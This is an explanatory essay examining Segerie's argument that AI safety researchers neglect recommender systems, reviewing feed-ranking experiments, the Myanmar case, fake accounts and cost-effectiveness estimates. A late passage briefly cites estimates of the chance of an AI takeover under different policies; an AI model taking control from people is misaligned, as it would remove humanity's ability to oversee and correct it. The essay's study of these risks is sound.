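# Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's 2024 argument that AI safety researchers neglect recommender systems

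## The post, its author and where the argument came from

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, head of the French AI safety centre CeSIA, published the short essay *Are we dropping the ball on Recommendation AIs?* in late 2024. He posted it on LessWrong, a discussion site whose members have long worried about advanced AI, and on the EA Forum, where supporters of effective altruism debate how to do the most good. Segerie argues that the software that chooses what people see online worsens public knowledge and politics. He thinks this makes a catastrophe from advanced AI more likely, and that people who work on AI safety have probably neglected the problem.

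He calls such software "recommendation AI", though the usual name is recommender system. It sorts a list, and his argument depends on how it does so. It is much more limited than the AI that most concerns his readers, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. They fear that AGI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, which they call existential risk.

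### How a recommender system orders a feed

Facebook, YouTube and TikTok each hold far more items than a program could examine closely every time someone opens the app, so the software works in stages. It first uses quick methods to gather candidates, typically hundreds or thousands, such as recent posts from accounts the user follows, videos on subjects close to those of videos the user finished, and items popular with people who have similar histories. A slower, more accurate model then estimates how likely the user is to like each candidate, comment on it, share it, watch it to the end or hide it. The software combines the estimates for each candidate into a single score, sorts the candidates by score and shows the top of the list, often after final adjustments such as spacing out posts from the same account.

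In simplified form the score is a weighted sum:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each reaction)

The company trains a model on records of users' past behavior to estimate the probabilities. People at the company choose the weights, which determine how much a comment counts relative to a like.

Suppose a platform has two posts to place, counts only likes and comments, and gives each like a weight of 1. These numbers are invented.

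| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment has weight 1 | Score if a comment has weight 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 1% | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Post B | 5% | 4% | 0.09 | 0.65 |

With equal weights, post A ranks first. If a comment counts for as much as 15 likes, post B ranks first by a wide margin, although neither the posts nor the user has changed. The order flips once a comment counts for more than about 1.7 likes, because the two scores are equal when 0.10 + 0.01w = 0.05 + 0.04w, where w is the weight of a comment.

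The same weights can also order the same posts differently for another user. Someone who almost never comments might have a 0.2% chance of commenting on A and a 0.4% chance of commenting on B, with the same chances of a like as before. With a comment weight of 15, A scores 0.13 and B scores 0.11, so this user sees A first.

Most platforms train their recommenders to predict and increase engagement, which is measured activity such as likes, comments, shares and watch time. Whether a post is true, or whether the user will later be glad to have read it, affects the post's ranking score only by changing the chance of a reaction. A company can choose to add a term for such things, for instance a negative weight on the chance that the user reports the post.

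The engineers who build these systems do not find them especially mysterious. The methods are fairly old, and teams improve the systems by giving one group of users a changed version, leaving another group with the old one, and keeping the change if the chosen measure rises. In music recommendation at one large technology company, a gain of half a percent on a secondary measure counted as a major win. This process can produce a feed that provokes quarrels even if no one at the company wanted that, because each change is judged only by whether it raises the measure. The company could choose a different measure, and most of the remedies Segerie favours start with that choice.

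To show how much depends on such choices, he cites a 2017 YouTube estimate that recommendations accounted for 70% of viewing on the site. That figure measures how people reached videos. It includes clicks on a favourite channel's new video on the homepage, even though the viewer might have searched for it anyway. Only an experiment that changes the ranking can show how different people's viewing would be under another one.

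### What Segerie claimed, and how firmly

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie came to recommender systems from mainstream AI safety. In 2022 he co-founded ML4Good, which runs bootcamps for people who want to work in the field. CeSIA, the centre he heads, also tries to raise questions about AI with the French public. Its newsletter article *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA* reports an OpinionWay survey, commissioned by the centre, in which 8% of respondents wanted to speed up AI development in France and Europe, while 42% wanted to slow it sharply or pause it temporarily. The "we" in the title of Segerie's post therefore refers to the AI safety community, and he is asking whether its members, himself included, have overlooked something.

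He argues that recommender systems amplify existential risk by weakening democracies, feeding conflict, leaving important subjects unseen and giving propagandists a tool. In a footnote he sketches one way the harm could reach AI, in which bad recommendations lead to poor public understanding, which produces misinformed politicians who make catastrophic decisions about transformative AI. As signs that better systems are possible, he points to European regulation, Taiwan's experiments with digital democracy and Tournesol, a non-profit based in Lausanne, Switzerland, that recommends YouTube videos based on volunteers' judgments. He concludes that people who want to reduce the risk from AI might be comparatively effective working on recommender systems.

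Segerie makes the argument cautiously. He says he is still a bit new to the topic and might be wrong in important ways. He concedes that it is hard to show that recommender systems directly cause the decline of democracy, and he doubts that malicious exploitation, one of the four harms he lists, matters much for AGI safety. He concludes that he is "tempted to say" that "we are probably dropping the ball".

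Segerie's most important hedge is that he recommends the work to people whose AI timelines (their estimates of how long remains before AGI or superintelligence) are over 10 years, because the chain of events in his footnote is long. A better feed must first come into use, through law or a company's own decision. Its readers must then come to understand more, and their understanding must reach the politicians who will decide about AI. If superintelligence arrives before then, the reform may still have been good for society, but it won't have affected the decisions he is worried about. Someone who expects AGI in three years could therefore accept every harm on Segerie's list and still, by his own reasoning, have reason to work on something else.

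Near the top of the post, Segerie says that good recommender systems could be "incredibly beneficial", for example by helping people engage with important issues, but that he will not discuss this. The body of the post is almost entirely about harms.

The post attracted little notice. On the EA Forum it still had no comments in early 2025. On LessWrong it drew a short and mostly friendly discussion. One reader there was surprised at how little karma (the site's score from readers' votes) the post had received, and asked to hear from anyone who considered the topic a complete distraction. Nobody in the thread answered at length, so it is unclear whether the post's readers agreed with Segerie, disagreed with him or paid the post little attention.

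### Hoang's case for aligning today's algorithms

Segerie thanks Lê Nguyên Hoang, a co-founder of Tournesol, for comments and contributions. Hoang had been making a more ambitious version of the argument for years. In a 2020 EA Forum essay, he argued that short-term AI alignment was then the top priority cause, whether or not one worried about AGI. The essay drew on several years of discussion among a small group based mostly in Lausanne. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want from it. Hoang used "short-term alignment" to mean aligning the large algorithms already in use, above all YouTube's video recommender.

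Hoang begins with language, writing, the printing press and the computer, which he thinks were arguably the greatest disruptions in human history. Each changed how people store or spread information. He argues that almost all work, including that of effective altruists, is now information work, so whoever controls the flow of information has great power over everything else. He thinks a handful of algorithms control more of that flow than all humans combined. He ranks YouTube's first, citing its two billion users, a billion hours of viewing a day and the same 70% share that Segerie cited four years later.

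He then goes through the causes effective altruists care about and asks how a recommender that served people's considered aims could help each one. More people might vaccinate their children or give to charities that save lives cheaply. More might learn how industrial farms treat animals and try meat substitutes. A feed that rewarded users for changing their minds could encourage intellectual honesty, whereas sarcasm and offence now earn likes.

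The essay suggests many such possibilities but measures few of them. Hoang takes the World Health Organization's count of 140,000 measles deaths in 2018 and supposes, without citing a study, that better information could have prevented 10% of them. That makes 14,000 lives, a little under the "tens of thousands" he writes of. Elsewhere he relies on a conversation in which Ed Winters, a vegan campaigner with a YouTube channel, agreed that the algorithm seemed to control most of the views on his videos. Such evidence makes it plausible that recommenders matter to many causes but, as a reader objected at the time, it does not show that changing them would do more good than the work already funded for those causes.

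Hoang says that existential risk is the real reason he cares about the subject, and he connects it with recommenders in three ways. First, an aligned recommender could show more people videos about the long-term future and make such concerns respectable. Second, aligning present-day systems is easier to explain to scientists, engineers and politicians than aligning hypothetical ones, so it could attract the thousands of specialists he thinks the long-term problem will need. Third, the research would be good practice. A recommender that serves millions of people who disagree has to combine their judgments, which is a problem of social choice, the theory of how to turn many preferences into one decision. Hoang expects the builders of more powerful AI to face the same problem, and he suspects that working on it now may teach them more than speculating about future machines.

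Segerie kept only part of Hoang's argument. Hoang hoped that recommenders could spread concern about the long term, while Segerie complains that current systems leave AI safety and other important subjects without attention. He reduces the argument from practice to a footnote about Tournesol, where he mentions that some people consider its mathematical and philosophical problems central to any collaborative approach to alignment. He drops the argument from recruitment and gives much more space than Hoang did to polarization, war and propaganda. He concludes only that working on recommenders is a reasonable option for people with long timelines, whereas Hoang considered it a top priority for everybody.

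Because of these differences, a finding that recommenders do little political harm would weaken Segerie's argument much more than Hoang's argument from practice. Segerie ties the importance of the work to the damage that present systems do. Hoang's argument could still hold, because researchers might learn something useful by aligning recommenders anyway.

### The counter-report to the French AI Commission

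Many of Segerie's points also appear, in similar words, in a French policy document from about the same period. On 13 March 2024 the Commission de l'intelligence artificielle, which the French government had set up with Anne Bouverot and Philippe Aghion as chairs, published its report on how France should respond to AI. The first part is organized as questions, with short sections on whether AI can harm the quality of information (1.7) and whether to prepare for an AI that is smarter than people (1.12). The Commission put these two subjects under separate headings, whereas Segerie's argument is that the first bears on the second.

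Pause IA, a French campaign group that promotes an international treaty on AI, set out to answer the Commission. Its draft English summary, *Counter-Expertise to the AI Commission Report*, still had blanks for the numbers of supporting experts and organisations. In it, the group called the report a missed opportunity and mainly criticised the Commission's method, accusing the Commission of disregarding, without justification, the opinions of a significant portion of AI experts.

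Pause IA brings up recommender systems in section 3.2.4 of the counter-report, where it criticises what the Commission wrote about the quality of information. Hoang and his collaborator Jean-Lou Fourquet validated that section. Segerie and CeSIA supported the counter-report as a whole.

Pause IA was working on the counter-report by the summer of 2024. After that year's parliamentary elections, a member of the group wrote in a comment on the LessWrong post *Introduction to French AI Policy* that they were preparing a counter to the Commission. Segerie's post followed within months. He thanks Hoang in it but does not mention the counter-report. The two texts may be similar because one drew on the other, or because both drew on Hoang, who contributed to each.

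When the same examples appear in both texts, the second is not independent confirmation of the first, because a few French speakers who knew each other's work developed this argument together. Their agreement adds little to the evidence that each of them cites.

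## How recommender systems are said to raise the risk of catastrophe

That evidence has to support all three steps of the chain in Segerie's footnote, which runs from bad recommendations to a poorly informed public, then to misinformed politicians, then to catastrophic decisions about AI. Each step can fail separately. If each had an even chance of holding, independently of the others, the whole chain would have a one in eight chance. Effects can also shrink from one step to the next. If a better feed made voters slightly better informed, and that made politicians slightly wiser, AI policy might change even less.

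Segerie also explains why each harm matters for AGI safety, and someone who doubts the chain in the footnote could still accept one of these shorter arguments. He does not want democracy to deteriorate in the US and other countries that are moving towards AGI. He thinks international tension could make an AI race between countries more likely. He also calls it a "huge bottleneck" that most people and policymakers know little about the risks of AI.

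### Weakened democracy

Segerie argues that ranking content for engagement often polarizes people and so weakens democracies. He says democracy has declined worldwide since about 2012, when social media use was spreading fast. As evidence of the decline, he cites reports by V-Dem, a Swedish institute that uses experts' ratings to score countries' political institutions, and by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation.

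This is only a correlation, as Segerie recognises. Many countries were still recovering from the 2008 financial crisis in those years. Taiwan, which he praises for becoming more democratic over the same decade, also had many Facebook and YouTube users. The spread of social media is also not the same as the spread of recommender systems. Twitter introduced its ranked feed only in 2016 (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*), so its ranking cannot have started a decline that began four years earlier.

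Facebook's 2018 ranking change is better evidence, because it concerns the ranking itself. The company began to favour posts that prompted interactions between people, such as comments. According to internal documents leaked in 2021, the posts that drew the most comments were often divisive. Segerie adds that this gave politicians a reason to take more extreme positions to stay visible. If he is right, the change affected what people published as well as what they saw, and its political effects would have reached people who never used Facebook.

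Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, directly tested whether engagement ranking selects hostile posts. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that the site's ranking would have shown each user, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then judged all the tweets in random order. The ranked tweets expressed more hostility towards the user's political opponents than the latest ones, by 0.24 standard deviations, and more anger, by 0.47. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary, and researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.) Users also felt worse about their opponents after reading the ranked tweets.

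Users rated the political tweets in the ranked list lower than those in the chronological one, although Twitter's tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the tweets by what each user said they wanted to see, anger and hostility fell, mostly because the new order dropped tweets from the other side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common.

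### The polarization model in the third footnote

Segerie writes that recommenders create waves of hate in which users mostly see views that "reinforce their disdain for opposing beliefs". In a footnote to this, he quotes a 2022 paper by Petter Törnberg, a social scientist who built a computer model of polarization. The quotation fits the sentence badly, because Törnberg argues that digital media polarize people by bringing them into contact "outside our local bubble" rather than by isolating them from opposing views.

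His model extends one by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, as *The impact of digital media-driven affective polarisation on epidemic dynamics* (2025) explains. Simulated people have a party allegiance and a set of other traits, such as opinions and tastes. They tend to interact with people who resemble them, and they copy one of the other person's traits each time. If they meet only their neighbours, each neighbourhood settles on its own mixture of traits, and people disagree with their party on some things and agree with their opponents on others. If they can also meet strangers far away, they pick out those who resemble them, and they can find people who share their party anywhere. Traits then spread along party lines until a person's party predicts most of their other traits, and the society splits in two even as people become more like those they talk to.

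The model has no ranking algorithm. A chronological feed full of distant strangers could produce the same split, and a ranking that showed everyone a balanced range of national opinion would not restore the local mixture, though a feed that favoured neighbours might. Facebook's 2018 change, which Segerie counts as a harm, was partly a step in that direction. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) recounts that the change moved posts by media organisations down in favour of friends and family. The footnote and the text can be reconciled if people come to despise their opponents through seeing the worst of them from far away. But then the contact itself is partly to blame, and better ranking would solve only part of the problem.

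### Experiments on political attitudes

When Segerie wrote, the best-known experiment on the question had found no significant effect on polarization. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues described it in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023). They worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to give randomly chosen users a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020, around the US presidential election. The study covered more than 20,000 consenting users on each platform. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, they saw about half as much uncivil content but over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources. They did not differ significantly from other users in affective polarization, which is dislike and distrust between supporters of opposing parties, or in how far apart they stood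 on issues.

*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes a companion experiment on echo chambers. Researchers cut the content Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no detectable change in eight measures of political attitudes.

These results are weaker evidence of harmlessness than they look. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, partly to reduce the reach of untrustworthy news. In Meta's data, untrustworthy news fell by about 24% as a share of all news views over a period that overlapped with the experiment. Guess and colleagues were therefore comparing the chronological feed with a ranked feed that showed less untrustworthy news than usual. Their participants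 also still saw posts that friends had found through ranked feeds.

In the Meta experiments, changing people's feeds for about six weeks moved affective polarization by less than 0.03 standard deviations, compared with a nationwide rise of 1.1. In the Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, the economist Tom Cunningham concluded that the experiments were too small to test whether social media had contributed substantially to that rise, though he saw other reasons to doubt that it had. An effect of 0.03 would explain less than 3% of the rise if it occurred once, but more than all of it if it were repeated every six weeks for ten years and accumulated.

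Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, targeted a narrower set of posts and found an effect. They wrote a browser extension that re-sorted X (formerly Twitter) as people used it. A language model identified political posts that expressed several kinds of partisan hostility or contempt for democracy. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users took part for ten days, the last seven with altered feeds. Users whose extension moved these posts down ended 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more of them ended 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers estimate that this equals roughly three years of the national trend. The margins of error were wide, and the first result could be anything from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees.

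An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain thought that this reconciled the earlier findings, because changing how much hatred people see has a measurable effect even though changing which side they hear from does little. The expert cautioned against generalising from a heated election campaign and from users whose feeds were already full of politics. Another of the study's findings complicates Segerie's account. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones, so engagement ranking may spread hostility mainly by spreading politics.

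*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest and largest test of this kind. From September 2024 to February 2025, the researchers altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American desktop users. The study had 9,386 participants, including a control group, and tested five rankings. One raised posts that showed qualities such as compassion or reasoning, and another did the same while lowering insults and outrage. Two replaced political posts, one with posts likely to appeal to both parties and the other with posts that broke party stereotypes. The fifth added news from 95 credible outlets. Taken together, the five rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees.

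Stray and colleagues suspect that the effect had levelled off by the time they measured it. This gives some reason to doubt that small effects add up year after year, but the evidence is weak because nobody has tested the same change over both a week and several years. They also expect a platform that adopted such a ranking to achieve more than they did, because their extension could not reach phones and people who write posts had no reason to change their style for a few thousand readers. None of these experiments measured the effects on writers, which are central to the account of Facebook's 2018 change.

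The measured effects are closer to zero on YouTube, the platform that matters most to Hoang and Tournesol. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an imitation of the site and ran four experiments with 8,883 people, using videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of them, viewers chose what to watch next from four recommendations, which were either balanced or tilted three to one towards the slant of the last video. Tilted recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on their opinions. The few significant shifts were at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The fourth experiment used increasingly extreme videos to test the "rabbit hole" theory that YouTube leads viewers to ever more extreme material. In the real YouTube recommendations that the researchers had collected,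 however, extreme videos led to slightly more moderate ones. The average session lasted 23 minutes, so the study cannot rule out effects from years of viewing. It also cannot rule out effects on a small group of susceptible people.

In an experiment on X, Gauthier and colleagues found larger effects, but on policy opinions and not on hostility (affective polarization). In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Roughly 1,200 of them had been using the chronological feed. Those in this group who were switched to the ranked feed became more conservative in their views on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations. They were 7.4 percentage points less likely to think well of Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump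 unacceptable.

Turning the ranking off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it. Gauthier and colleagues explain this by the accounts people follow. The ranked feed led some users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after returning to chronological order. The same process could explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect when they turned off Facebook's ranking, since Facebook users had been choosing whom to follow under the ranking's influence for years. However, people who had chosen a chronological feed may differ from other users, and the direction of the shift depends on one company's ranking at one time. The experiment shows that a feed can change political opinions within weeks, but not that the people whose opinions changed became less well informed.

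### Myanmar and the risk of conflict

In 2017 Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, members of a Muslim minority, out of the country. Segerie, citing Amnesty International, writes that Facebook's systems failed to stop hatred of the Rohingya and sometimes promoted it. In a 2022 report, Amnesty supported this claim and went further, concluding that Meta substantially contributed to the violations of the Rohingya's human rights. The share of the deaths caused by recommendations is still unknown, because the army had its own reasons and propaganda, and no one can observe what would have happened if Facebook had ranked posts differently.

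The experiments do little to weaken this example, because all of them took place in the United States, where people can check a feed against many other sources. In Myanmar, Facebook was nearly the whole internet for many people. A feed might do far more damage there than any American study could detect.

The step from Myanmar to an AI race is much less well supported. Segerie lists the storming of the US Capitol, far-right mobilisation in Europe and the wars in Ukraine and Lebanon, but he doesn't explain how recommenders helped cause the wars. Hatred of a minority within one country also differs from rivalry between governments able to build AGI. Supporting this step would require evidence that feeds had made such governments more hostile to each other, and the post offers none.

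### Important news that few people see

Segerie thinks that false information gets too much attention compared with what he calls mute news, important information that few people see because nobody promotes it. His example is a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which he says got no visibility because it coincided with the footballer Lionel Messi's move to Paris Saint-Germain. The IPCC published the report on 9 August 2021, and the club announced the signing the next day. But newspapers in many countries put the report on their front pages, and the UN secretary-general drew wide coverage by calling it a "code red for humanity". Messi may well have received more attention, especially in France, but Segerie gives no figures for either story, and newspaper and television editors, as well as recommenders, influenced how much attention each received.

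The evidence that feeds push news down is better. Gauthier and colleagues found that on X, posts by news organisations appeared 58% less often in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, while posts by entertainment accounts appeared about a fifth more often. Facebook also made news less visible between 2021 and 2024, partly through deliberate policy rather than as a by-product of ranking for engagement. It stopped recommending political groups, banned news in Canada and removed its News tab.

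In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) tested whether recommendations also affect what people know. Their browser extension played videos from reliable and politically balanced news channels in the background, so that YouTube would take the user for someone interested in news. Over two weeks, news rose from 8% to 16% of recommendations for these users and from under 5% to 19% of what they watched. A banner urging people to watch the news had no detectable effect. Yet the 1,188 people whose data the researchers analysed became no better at judging whether claims were true, however much more news they watched, and their polarization and support for democratic norms did not change.

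Other experiments support the same conclusion. Guess and colleagues found no significant difference in knowledge of the election or the news, and Stray and colleagues found none in news knowledge across their five rankings. In another of the Meta experiments that Iyer describes, researchers removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Participants saw less content from untrustworthy sources, but in one analysis they also knew less about the news. Posts go viral through reshares, which had evidently been spreading real news as well as other content.

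These results are evidence against the general claim that worse feeds make the public worse informed, at least over weeks or months, but they are weaker evidence against Segerie's worry about AI. During an election campaign, people hear the main news from many sources, so a feed can add little to what they know. Someone who has never heard the argument that advanced AI could be dangerous might learn it from a single video. None of these researchers measured whether recommendations make people aware of a subject they would otherwise have missed.

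### Fake accounts

The last of the four harms is deliberate manipulation. Propagandists can use fake accounts to like and share a post as soon as it appears, so that the recommender predicts more engagement and shows it to real people. Segerie cites Viginum, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, which exposed a network of pro-Russian sites it named Portal Kombat. He also cites Facebook's removal of 30 billion fake accounts, and infers that most accounts on many platforms are probably fake. This does not follow, because the number of accounts removed does not measure the share of fakes among those that remain.

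By Segerie's own reasoning, this harm might matter more for AGI safety than he allows. If a badly informed public leads to bad decisions about AI, a government or company that wants a particular decision has a reason to misinform the public about AI. He gives no example of anyone doing so through fake accounts.

### From public knowledge to AI policy

The final step in the chain, from what the public knows to what politicians decide about AI, may never have been tested directly. The experiments measured the attitudes and behaviour of ordinary users, and voting was the closest they came to political decisions. Guess and colleagues found no difference in turnout. Gauthier and colleagues note that in another 2020 experiment, people who left Facebook before the election reported somewhat less net support for Trump, but the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

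Even a large effect on voters would leave much of AI policy unexplained. Politicians also learn about AI from officials, advisers, scientists and the companies that build it, and few voters choose candidates for their views on AI. Public worry does not change policy by itself. In CeSIA's survey, far more French respondents wanted to slow or pause AI than to speed it up, yet French governments have kept promoting investment in it.

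## Whether AI safety researchers should give this priority

Even if better feeds would improve AI policy a little, an AI safety researcher might do more good elsewhere. Effective altruists usually compare causes by scale (how large the problem is), neglectedness (how few resources it gets) and tractability (how much additional work would help). Segerie does not go through these questions in order, but near the end of his post he answers three possible objections in a few sentences each: that better content might reduce engagement on platforms, that many people might already be working on the problem, and that it might be less urgent than the risk from AI itself.

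### Whether better feeds cost engagement

Segerie isn't sure that quality and engagement conflict. His counterexample is Kurzgesagt, a YouTube channel of animated science videos, which he considers both highly engaging and mostly sound. The channel shows that a good video can find a huge audience, but not that YouTube could move good videos up the list without losing engagement. A recommender trained on engagement already shows Kurzgesagt to viewers who love it. Any change to its ranking would put a video above one with higher predicted engagement, so by the platform's own estimates it would lose some engagement. The loss may be small, and the platform may recover it if contented users stay for years, but a model that predicts only clicks and watch time doesn't measure that recovery.

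LessWrong's own developers faced this trade-off. *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW* reports that the site's recommender at first kept showing the same posts, the most clickbait-like ones. The developers made it rotate its choices and required half of them to be more than a year old. Fewer people clicked, which the developers accepted because they did not want the site to drift towards clickbait. The same changes would have reduced revenue at a company that sells advertising.

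In the comments on Segerie's post, a reader called alenoach asked whether companies fail to build more ethical recommenders mainly because it is hard to determine what is accurate and ethical, or because they are unwilling to lose part of their audience. Another commenter blamed incentives, since a company that profits from engagement becomes uncomfortable when a reform threatens that model. Ivan Vendrov, who had written about recommenders on the EA Forum, took the opposite view. He thought companies lacked research more than incentives, and pointed to Twitter's request for ways to measure the "health" of conversations and Facebook's decision to demote news. He believed most companies would optimize for a well-tested measure of how far a feed matches users' values, even if it slowed short-term growth. Yet he also described platforms as being in a race to the bottom for people's attention,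 which fits the incentives explanation better.

Researchers can help directly if companies lack a good measure, but if companies lack a reason to use one, the work falls mainly to regulators and campaigners. In *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, has since described six design trends that it thinks prove better feeds are possible. The more such designs exist, the harder it is to blame current feeds on a shortage of research.

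### Who already works on recommender systems

Segerie accepts that many people discuss fake news and social media, but he doubts that recommender systems are saturated with good research. He knows of no non-profit besides Tournesol that works on YouTube's algorithm. In a footnote, he adds Mozilla as a possible second, for a project that collected viewers' stories about videos YouTube had led them to and they regretted watching.

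Segerie counts only non-profits, which leaves out universities and companies. Yu, Haroon and colleagues, for instance, tested a way of steering YouTube towards news in 2024. In a 2019 essay, Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon estimated that thousands of people worked on recommenders, but guessed that fewer than 100 worked full-time on matching them to users' values. Researchers in the field have complained that their colleagues chase tiny gains in predictive accuracy. So Segerie may be right that little of the work addresses the problem he describes, even though the field is crowded. More people have taken it up since. KGI's *Better Feeds*, for example, contains guidance from a group of experts on designing recommenders for users' long-term benefit.

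One more person also adds less if academics and regulators are already working on recommender systems, even if no AI safety researcher ever has. A commenter on LessWrong asked what the community could do that larger efforts had not, naming Tristan Harris and Jaron Lanier, two well-known critics of the technology industry. Segerie doesn't identify any particular advantage that AI safety researchers would bring.

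Members of the AI safety community had already heard the argument several times, although "dropping the ball" suggests that they had not noticed the problem. Essays by Vendrov and Nixon and by Hoang had made the argument, and *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk* had asked alignment researchers to discuss the Tournesol project so that the community would not ignore it. At least one prominent researcher, Rohin Shah, had considered the case and rejected it.

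The reception of Segerie's post is only limited evidence. By April 2025 it had 41 points and 17 comments on LessWrong, according to his author page there. His announcement of CeSIA, published two months after the post, had 88 points, and his 2023 attack on interpretability research (the study of how AI models work inside) had 329. Segerie himself commented that he was surprised by the post's low score and invited objections, as *All of Charbel-Raphaël's Comments + Replies* confirms, but he received little criticism.

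### The other 80%

Segerie partly accepts the objection about urgency, so he recommends the work to people with long timelines. But he adds that someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% still has reason to improve society for the 80% chance that it doesn't happen.

A small calculation shows how much this establishes. Let the future be worth 1 if humanity avoids catastrophe and 0 if it doesn't, so that its expected value is now 0.8. Suppose a researcher can spend a career on either problem. Direct safety work would lower the probability of catastrophe by d. Recommender work would make the surviving world better by a fraction r, and through wiser politics it would also lower the probability of catastrophe by c. Then:

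gain from direct work = (0.8 + d) − 0.8 = d

gain from recommender work = (0.8 + c)(1 + r) − 0.8 ≈ 0.8r + c

The approximation drops the product of c and r, which is negligible when both are small. Recommender work is the better choice if 0.8r + c exceeds d. Segerie does not estimate r, c or d. His remark about the 80% shows only that recommender work has some value if it improves the surviving world at all. The same is true of mosquito nets and better schools, so the remark gives an AI safety researcher no reason to choose recommenders over any other good cause, or over AI safety.

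The size of r depends on how much of the future one counts. Suppose better feeds made life 1% better for 50 years and then had no further effect. Someone who counts only those 50 years would set r at 0.01, and direct work would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.8 percentage points to do as much good. Someone who counts 10,000 equally good years would set r at 0.00005, and direct work would have to lower the probability by only 0.004 points. People who work on existential risk often count the distant future. For those who do, the improvement to the surviving world adds almost nothing unless it lasts, and the choice depends on how c compares with d.

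For these readers, Segerie's argument therefore depends more on the political chain in his footnote than on the 80%. Estimates he quotes in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) suggest how much that chain could matter. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world makes roughly its present effort. With a strong international agreement and a slowdown, he first put it at about 7% and later at about 19%. On the later figures, the agreement would lower the chance of takeover by 26 percentage points. If better feeds made the agreement one percentage point more likely, c would be 0.01 × 0.26, or 0.26 percentage points. That is 65 times the benefit to the surviving world in the 10,000-year case.

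No one has shown that better feeds would make such an agreement even that much more likely. People who campaign for the agreement seek the same 26 points without first having to change what anyone sees on YouTube. Recommender work would be the better priority only if it moved politics more than the same effort spent on persuading politicians directly.

### Vendrov and Nixon's estimate

Vendrov and Nixon attempted the comparison that Segerie leaves out. They argued that aligning recommenders was one of the best causes open to effective altruists, particularly those with skills in computer science or product design. Their aligned recommender would give more weight to what Segerie calls volition, meaning what users would want if they had more information and more time to think.

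Their main argument was that work on recommender systems would help with aligning AGI. Intelligence agencies and companies constantly try to manipulate recommenders, so engineers who defend them learn which defences work. Users supply huge amounts of feedback, which lets researchers test ways of teaching a machine people's complicated goals, such as getting fit or seeing more of their friends. Few other learning systems offered this in 2019, but chatbots now do. They are also closer to the AI that alignment researchers worry about, so the argument is somewhat weaker today.

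They also saw ways success could backfire. If people came to trust their feeds, they might hand more power to other AI systems that did not deserve it. A company that learned to reduce users' anger could also use that ability to increase it. And a half-aligned system might suppress anger that people ought to feel, for example about a genocide.

Vendrov and Nixon based their estimate of the direct harm on how much time people spend on platforms with recommender systems. Facebook and YouTube each accounted for about a billion hours a day, and Netflix for 140 million. Their total, slightly more than the sum of these figures, was 2.4 billion hours a day, or 100 million years of human time every year. They assumed that an aligned recommender would make this time 1% better, which implies a loss of 1 million quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) a year, one QALY being a year of life in full health.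 The 1% is a guess, and they thought the result could easily be a hundred times too high or too low.

Vendrov and Nixon estimated the spillover to AGI alignment using figures from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good. It valued AI risk at 3 billion QALYs a year and estimated that doubling the effort on it, then about $10 million a year, would reduce the risk by about 1%. Vendrov and Nixon assumed that solving recommender alignment would solve between 1% and 10% of AGI alignment, and so would reduce the risk by 0.01% to 0.1%. They converted everything to 80,000 Hours' logarithmic scale, on which about two points represent a factor of ten.

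| | Scale | Neglectedness | Solvability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm from recommenders | 8 | 6–8 | 6–7 | 20–23 |
| Spillover to AI risk | 15 | 6–8 | 2–3 | 23–26 |

On the same scale, 80,000 Hours gave climate change 20 and AI risk 27. By these scores, recommenders are a serious cause, but even their highest score is below the one for working on AI risk directly.

The underlying figures favour direct work more strongly than the scores do. Reducing a problem worth 3 billion QALYs a year by 0.01% to 0.1% would be worth 300,000 to 3 million QALYs a year. This spillover is worth about as much as removing the direct harm, though the scores rate it some thirty times higher. Doubling direct work on AI risk would be worth 30 million QALYs a year. Vendrov wrote that he had "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything".

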